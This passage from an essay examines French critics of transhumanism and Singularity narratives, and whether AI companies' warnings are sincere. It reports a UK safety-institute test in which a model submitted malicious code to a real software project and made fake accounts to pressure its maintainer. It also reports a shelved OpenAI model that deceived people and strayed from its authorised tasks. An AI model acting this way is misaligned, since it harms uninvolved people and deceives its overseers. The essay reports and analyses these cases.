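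Some of the novel's openness also comes from its genre, since a detective story needs several suspects. This openness has a drawback, because a novelist who gives every character a different theory cannot turn out to be wrong. Vinge named the years 2005 and 2030 in his lecture, so anyone can check his prediction.

### Philofictions, schizofictions and counter-fictions

Kyrou's 2024 book takes its title from philofictions, works that drop the clichés of prevailing opinion and of the economy in order to question them. A philofiction can be a novel, a series, a video game or an art installation. Kyrou also intends the prefix *philo-* in its Greek sense of love or friendship. He argues for a love of fictions and is especially fond of those about friendship between people and other living things.

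Kyrou's favourite case is a robot in Becky Chambers's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), one of the books he named when Joignot (2025), in *2025 : Entre dystopie et utopie, nous vivons dans un monde de science-fiction*, asked him whether utopias had died out. The book is set on Panga, a moon whose inhabitants live within ecological limits. Long before the story begins, the robots left the factories. They wanted to experience real life, including death, so they stopped having themselves repaired. One of their descendants, built from recycled parts, befriends a monk who serves tea.

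Transhumanists hope to take from machines the ability to go on for ever, whereas Chambers's machines take mortality from living things. Unlike HAL 9000 or the Terminator, her robot has no wish to serve people or to rule them. Kyrou calls it a "conceptual character", a term from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari for a figure through whom an author thinks. He admits that the book is close to a fairy tale. It does not explain how anyone would build such an amiable machine. For Kyrou, much of the book's value is that nobody will mistake it for a forecast.

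Schizofictions, by contrast, damage people's judgment by making them confuse fiction with reality. Kyrou's examples are Silicon Valley's marketing, conspiracy theories and the populism of the far right. In *Philofictions* he describes a young French activist who called herself Estelle Redpill, after the pill that shows the hero of *The Matrix* the real world. Kyrou values the film as a new version of Plato's cave, whose prisoners take shadows for reality. But the activist took its story of a hidden, all-powerful manipulator literally, and became a muse of the identitarian far right.

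So one film can be a philofiction for one viewer and a schizofiction for another, and the terms describe how people use a story more than what is in it. That makes them hard to apply to Silicon Valley. When Musk says that machines will overtake people within thirty years, he is making a forecast and presents it as one. The forecast may resemble something from a novel, but so did the submarine, which is real. Calling the forecast a fiction mistaken for reality requires showing that it is false or unsupported, and comparing it with films cannot show either.

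Kyrou's remedy is counter-fictions, stories that oppose a dominant vision of the future by showing others. He wants them to decode the dominant story, contradict it, laugh at it and go beyond it. In 2018 he called for abrasive counter-fictions that would plunge readers into "the plurality of possible AIs", and some of the fiction he recommends does this. In Alain Damasio's short story "Lavée du silicium" (2024), a kind and practical AI built into a family's flat gradually becomes a drug that controls their lives. Li-Cam's novel *Visite* (2023) is set in a Europe where people still quarrel, and its "quants" know far more than today's systems and remain helpful. Philip K. Dick invented the Swibble, an artificial telepathic creature that reduces the political question of obedience to a plumbing job.

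It is unclear whether such stories change anything. Kyrou mentions feminists who dress as the handmaids from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* to protest against American anti-abortion laws. Atwood gave them a widely recognised image, but the Supreme Court still ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Kyrou acknowledges this weakness and calls the power of fiction a bet. He places his book close to a political manifesto and says that its commitments rule out any claim to scientific rigour about how fiction affects its audience.

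### "Right up against" AI

Kyrou is less hostile to the AI people use than his remarks on transhumanism might suggest. In autumn 2024 *Multitudes* published *L'IA, autrice de SF minable mais lectrice épatante*, a conversation between him and Jean Baret, a lawyer who writes science fiction. They find AI a lousy author of science fiction but an amazing reader of it. They want people to try generative AI for what it can concretely do, and to use the freest possible fiction to imagine where it may lead. They also want a critique that is neither for nor against technology on principle, and that takes account of programs that talk to their users like friends and apologise for their mistakes.

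Kyrou took the same line for a seminar at Orsay, near Paris, on 28 May 2025. The announcement, Centre d'Alembert's *De l'histoire passée aux perspectives futures* (2025), gives his title as a question: what if the imaginaries of AI were antidotes to its poisons? According to the summary, AI deserves to be experimented with, criticised and kept at a proper distance, partly by going back to the sources of those who now impose their AI on everyone else. Kyrou filled a gap in his 2018 paper by tracing the implant Musk dreams of to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and added that Banks had imagined it much more critically. The summary ends with a pun, *soyons tout contre l'IA*, which can mean "let us be completely against AI" or "let us be right up against it".

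No later statement by Kyrou on AI was found, nor was anything by him from 2026. His argument therefore predates this year's AI-generated mathematics and the announcements by several company heads that the Singularity had begun.

### What a belief can get right

The sociologist Calheiros (2019) has examined the charge that transhumanism is a belief more closely than Kyrou has. *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes* studies what transhumanists write and hope for, and finds much that sounds religious. Transhumanists call their own goal "transcendence". Julian Huxley, who gave the movement its name, wanted an ideology comparable to the traditional religions. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six stages, in the last of which it "wakes up", and describes the Singularity as an essentially spiritual undertaking. Calheiros sees in this the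 influence of the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, for whom evolution leads to a cosmic Christ. That would give Kyrou's remark about Christ a historical basis, but the link is partly a guess. Kurzweil cites a book that draws on Teilhard, and Calheiros thinks he has probably come across Teilhard directly, but Bostrom disputes the influence.

Even so, she considers it reductive to call transhumanism a religion, because its members do not see it as one and do not look to existing faiths for spiritual nourishment. She prefers the sociologist Georg Simmel's term "religiosity", a trusting relation to something higher, which people can have towards art, their country or science as well as towards God. She finds expectations free of all doubt mainly among those who want a superior machine to carry humanity to its next stage, which she says is not the most widely shared view. Kyrou's phrase "blind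 faith" therefore fits that group better than the movement as a whole.

Calheiros deliberately studies belief as an attitude and leaves aside whether what people believe is true. One transhumanist she quotes compares his hopes to human flight, which was a myth in the story of Icarus and became real a century ago. The comparison shows why a forecast's religious form can't settle whether it will come true, since people had dreamed of flying for thousands of years before engineers managed it. It doesn't show that immortality is coming, and that forecast has to be judged by what machines can do.

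In 2026, AI systems are writing papers on hundreds of open problems in mathematics, nearly the opposite of Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams. "Blind" is therefore a poor word for anyone who expects machines to become much more capable soon. But succeeding in mathematics is far from surpassing people at everything. The papers also don't show that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, the feedback loop on which both Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments depend.

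Kyrou's charge is much stronger against the hopes of uploading a mind, merging with machines or living for ever. The mathematics has no bearing on those hopes, and nobody has comparable results to support them.

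## Other French critics, and the claim that fear of AI serves its makers

Kyrou asked whether Silicon Valley's leaders tell the story of superintelligence out of naivety or calculation, and left the question open. Three other French critics have taken firmer positions. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, thinks the big companies gain publicity and political influence from the story. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8, thinks the story hides the people who make the decisions. The essayist Gabriel Azaïs thinks it distracts from a kind of servitude that has already begun.

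### Ganascia and the two kinds of autonomy

Ganascia (2017), in *Le mythe de la Singularité*, wrote that the case for the Singularity follows the needs of a story more than those of logic. In a passage that Kyrou quotes, Ganascia distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". A machine is autonomous in the technical sense if a chain of material causes runs from its sensors to a decision and then to an action, with no outside agent intervening. In the philosophical sense, autonomy is the ability to give oneself one's own law, which includes choosing one's own purposes. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, trying things out and receiving a reward when they do well. The person who sets this up chooses what earns the reward, and the machine cannot change it. A program can therefore teach itself to play Go better than any human being without having chosen to play Go.

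Ganascia concluded from this, in his article for The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), that machines "pose no existential threat to humanity", because they have no will of their own and remain bound to the objectives that people assign to them. His conclusion depends almost entirely on this lack of will, because he concedes that machines are overtaking human cognitive faculties in most fields. He also concedes that sixty years of research had neither proved nor disproved AI's founding conjecture, that every mental faculty can be described precisely enough for a computer to reproduce it.

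Ganascia still held this view six years later. In Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), he cited Blaise Pascal, who said that what his calculating machine did came nearer to thought than anything animals do, but that nothing it did suggested a will. Ganascia then imagined a self-driving car with preferences. When its owner asks to go to the beach, the car refuses because there is too much sand and drives to a cinema with a clean car park instead. He said such a car would be a disaster and that, fortunately, it does not exist.

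But a perfectly obedient car can be a disaster too. If its owner tells it only to reach the beach as fast as possible, it may run people over on the way without wanting anything. Bostrom's paperclip machine is the same case on a larger scale, and he never supposed that it had a will in Ganascia's sense. Ganascia (2019), in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, notes that engineers increasingly use "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour is both unpredictable and effective, which is a worrying combination if the machine's goal is badly chosen.

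A small real example comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. Its researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. It didn't need purposes of its own to target an outsider, since it was working on a test that people had set.

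The incident also partly supports Ganascia. The testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so human decisions exposed the outsider, and the episode is weak evidence about ordinary use. But it also shows that being "bound to the objectives we assign" guarantees little. Developers choose what to reward during training, but they can't tell from those choices what the model will do in a situation the training never covered. Anthropic, which had trained the model, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that October.

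### Science first, or fiction first?

Kyrou reports the autonomy argument without disputing it, but he disagrees with Ganascia about fiction. Ganascia wrote that the results of science originally fed the imagination of novelists and film-makers, but that scientists and engineers now take the justifications for their research from science fiction. Kyrou replied that imaginaries exist before research as well as after it. In his view, Silicon Valley's mistake is to confuse science with fiction, which would be a mistake even if the science had come first. He wants the two to feed each other constantly without anyone confusing them.

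The history supports Kyrou. Marvin Minsky helped to invent HAL 9000, and Ganascia himself points out that an early version of the Singularity appeared in a short story by Isaac Asimov. But Ganascia's sentence is about justifications, and he is right about those, because a novel can't show that an idea will work, even if an engineer got the idea from it.

Leroux and Larivée (2025), of the University of Montreal, take up the point in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* with an example that Ganascia also discusses, the Human Brain Project. The European Union put about a billion dollars into the project, which aimed to simulate the brain on a supercomputer, and more than a hundred researchers objected to its management, aims and cost. Leroux and Larivée think popular fiction makes such projects look achievable to the people who fund them, but they do not show that anyone who approved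 this one had science fiction in mind.

Kyrou would presumably agree that a novel is not evidence, since his word "schizofiction" refers to confusing the two, so he and Ganascia are closer than their exchange suggests. Ganascia has also published a novel, under the name Gabriel Naëj. In it, a young man's mother arranges for her consciousness to be downloaded into a robot after her death. To her son's dismay, she has chosen the most beautiful body available, that of a sex robot. The novel would fit well among the stories Kyrou considers counter-fictions.

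Ganascia's practical remedy, though, is political. He told Visionary Marketing that people should be wary of those who own the technology, and named Sam Altman. He also said that if people accepted Elon Musk's brain chips as protection against AI, Musk would decide what was in their heads, which would be the worst dictatorship ever imagined. Kyrou had objected to the same implant mainly because it rests on a poor idea of what a human being is. Ganascia's objection is more useful to a legislator because it holds even if the implant works perfectly.

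### Alombert on who disappears behind the machine

Alombert explains why the owners can be hard to see. Her *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, published in the online review *La Vie des idées* in February 2025, begins by examining vocabulary. Phrases such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "conversational agent" attribute to devices mental abilities traditionally reserved for people. She writes that these metaphors seem innocent but run through transhumanism, which she considers the main ideology of Silicon Valley and one that serves its industry.

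She takes the mechanism from a 1980 lecture by the philosopher Georges Canguilhem. Scientists had legitimately used the computer as a model to guide their research on the brain. Advertisers then picked up expressions such as "artificial brain", and the model became propaganda that concealed decision-makers "behind the anonymity of the machine". A bank that tells a customer "the algorithm turned you down" does this on a small scale by hiding whoever at the bank chose the algorithm and the threshold. Accounts of the British test that say "the model attacked a software project" likewise leave out the people who had turned off its safeguards. But naming them all would not have made the model easier to predict.

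Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine (2026) take the argument further in a three-way conversation in *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*. Alombert says that no purely human intelligence has ever existed, because people have always thought with the help of tools, from cut flints to ChatGPT. For her, a contest between human and machine minds therefore makes no sense, and asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent is like asking whether a chair is sitting or standing. She thinks such comparisons usually take the politics out of the subject and can also harm people, since treating humans as mere calculating machines makes it seem reasonable to replace them. She also distrusts announcements of absolute novelty because they tend to stupefy their audience, an effect close to the *sidération* that Kyrou blames on stories about the end of the world.

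The chair comparison proves less than she wants. Whatever one calls the ability, researchers can measure whether a program solves problems that people find hard, and a machine's usefulness and danger both depend on that. Alombert also argues in her 2025 essay that language models cannot produce anything new, because they calculate the most probable sequence of words and so eliminate whatever is original. Leroux and Larivée similarly say that AI cannot generate anything beyond the data people give it. The AI-generated papers of 2026 on open mathematical problems are strong evidence against both claims, since a proof that nobody had found before is new however the machine arrived at it. Alombert's separate worry about ordinary writing may well be justified. If millions of people let the same few models write for them, and later models learn from the results, prose could become more uniform.

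Her alternative comes from Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to the king of Egypt as a remedy for forgetfulness, and the king replies that people who rely on it will stop using their memories. Plato calls writing a *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison. Kyrou applied the word to science fiction in 2018. Alombert applies it to algorithms, and says they become a poison when private companies develop them for profit against the interests of the population.

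Alombert gives two institutions as examples of her remedy. On Wikipedia, contributors debate and check one another's texts under public rules. Tournesol is a platform that an association of the same name developed under the mathematician Lê Nguyen Hoang. Citizens rate videos there for reliability and importance, and an algorithm recommends videos based on these ratings instead of view counts. Alombert's proposal to change who runs the machines is easier to test than Kyrou's proposal to change what people read and watch. But neither of her examples does what a language model does, and she does not explain who would pay for a cooperative language model.

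### Azaïs and the servitude that is already here

Azaïs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, an essay the site Ill Will published in English in April 2025, starts from two public warnings. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI research, and in May a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Azaïs argues that the tale of a machine turning on its makers discourages more rational criticism, which would also see in AI a risk of "enslavement" or of people becoming superfluous.

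Azaïs uses "enslavement" to mean a gradual process. AI researchers break reasoning, speech and decisions into tasks that a computer can handle. Police forces, courts, schools and recruiters then use the results, and people learn to present themselves in a form the system can process. In the end "man behaves and acts like a machine". The idea comes from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who in 1977 described technology as a system that develops in its own direction, whatever its users intend.

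Ganascia wants to expose the Singularity as a myth. Azaïs thinks that arguments against the myth help it, because part of its appeal is that of a fantasy or a false pretence. He also thinks it isn't enough to call the myth a marketing ploy, "even if it is that also". Satellite navigation, ChatGPT, the detection of skin cancer and autonomous weapons have very little in common, and in his account the myth makes them look like a single thing called AI. He also discusses a case from late 2017, when the creators of a Google program called the system it had designed its "child". Kyrou had used the same case to show how technical progress excites Silicon Valley's imagination. Azaïs thinks engineers talk this way to make up for control they have already lost to the technology.

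He proposes to read the Singularity as an allegory of the present, and to recover the meaning that *Frankenstein* had before people turned it into a belief in all-powerful technology. He is the closest of the three critics to Kyrou here, because both think that people should respond to a badly read story by reading it better. But an allegory cannot turn out to be false, so someone who wants to know whether a particular AI system might escape its operators' control will learn nothing from it.

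Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test the claim that fear of a future catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the harm AI does now. Headlines in a survey are a weak influence compared with years of films and speeches, so Azaïs could still be right about the culture as a whole. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, because a society that had handed most of its decisions to machines would find it harder to stop one that went wrong.

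### Who has warned, and what they stood to gain

According to Leroux and Larivée, Ganascia says technology companies spread alarm about their own products for publicity, for political gain and out of a human taste for excess. He compares them to a *pompier pyromane*, a fireman who starts fires. Leroux and Larivée add that the companies risk almost nothing, because if the Singularity never comes, nobody will hold the alarm against them and most people will be relieved. They compare this with the millennium bug of 2000. The comparison is unfortunate because the bug was a real fault that programmers spent years repairing, so the lack of major problems that New Year does not show that the worry was unfounded.

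A better example in the same article concerns computer chips. In 2022 the head of Nvidia said that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was dead. A few days later the head of Intel said it was alive. Nvidia's graphics chips gain speed by doing many calculations in parallel, while Intel needed investors to believe that it could keep shrinking components. Anyone who knew the two businesses could have predicted what each head would say, whereas Kyrou's account of Musk and Zuckerberg doesn't allow such a prediction.

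Some events since 2023 fit the theory well. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and went on to sell ever more capable systems. In November 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes laws that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out.

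Selling AI while warning about it does not show which reading is right. A cynic would do it for publicity, but someone who sincerely expected others to build the technology anyway might also prefer to build it first and more carefully, which is a version of Vinge's argument that no ban can hold. Amodei's plan is better evidence. Self-interest easily explains why he opposes a general pause, and why Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who also run leading AI companies, backed his earlier call for a slowdown. It explains the waiting period less well, because that rule would bind whoever was ahead, often Anthropic itself, and give rivals time to catch up. Sacks's accusation would be stronger if the plan placed its main burden on small companies. His own position invites the same suspicion, since technology investors can lose money when governments regulate the industry.

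The interests of AI companies cannot explain why Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher at the University of Montreal, signed both warnings in 2023. The issue of The UNESCO Courier with Ganascia's article also carried an interview with Bengio, titled "Countering the monopolization of research", so he hardly started out as a spokesman for the companies. In 2019, according to Leroux and Larivée, he was still saying that a two-year-old child easily outdid the neural networks of the day. He became alarmed after the systems had improved, as one would expect if he was responding to evidence. Academics also have an interest in grants and fame, but that would be a different theory from Ganascia's. Kyrou might say that Bengio had absorbed the same films as everyone else, but he would then need to explain why Bengio did not become alarmed much earlier.

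In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Sincere worry explains the letter more simply than regulatory capture does. A slowdown imposed on everyone might protect the companies already in front, but employees who own shares in a fast-growing company would be risking their own money. The signatories could still be wrong about the danger, although they know the systems better than most outsiders.

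OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case for the idea that companies lose nothing by warning about AI. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. Even a company that talked about danger only as advertising could have withheld the model out of commercial caution, because few customers want to pay for software that deceives them. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the gap in its schedule was short. The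 decision is good evidence that the tests found a real fault, but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI expects the end of humanity.
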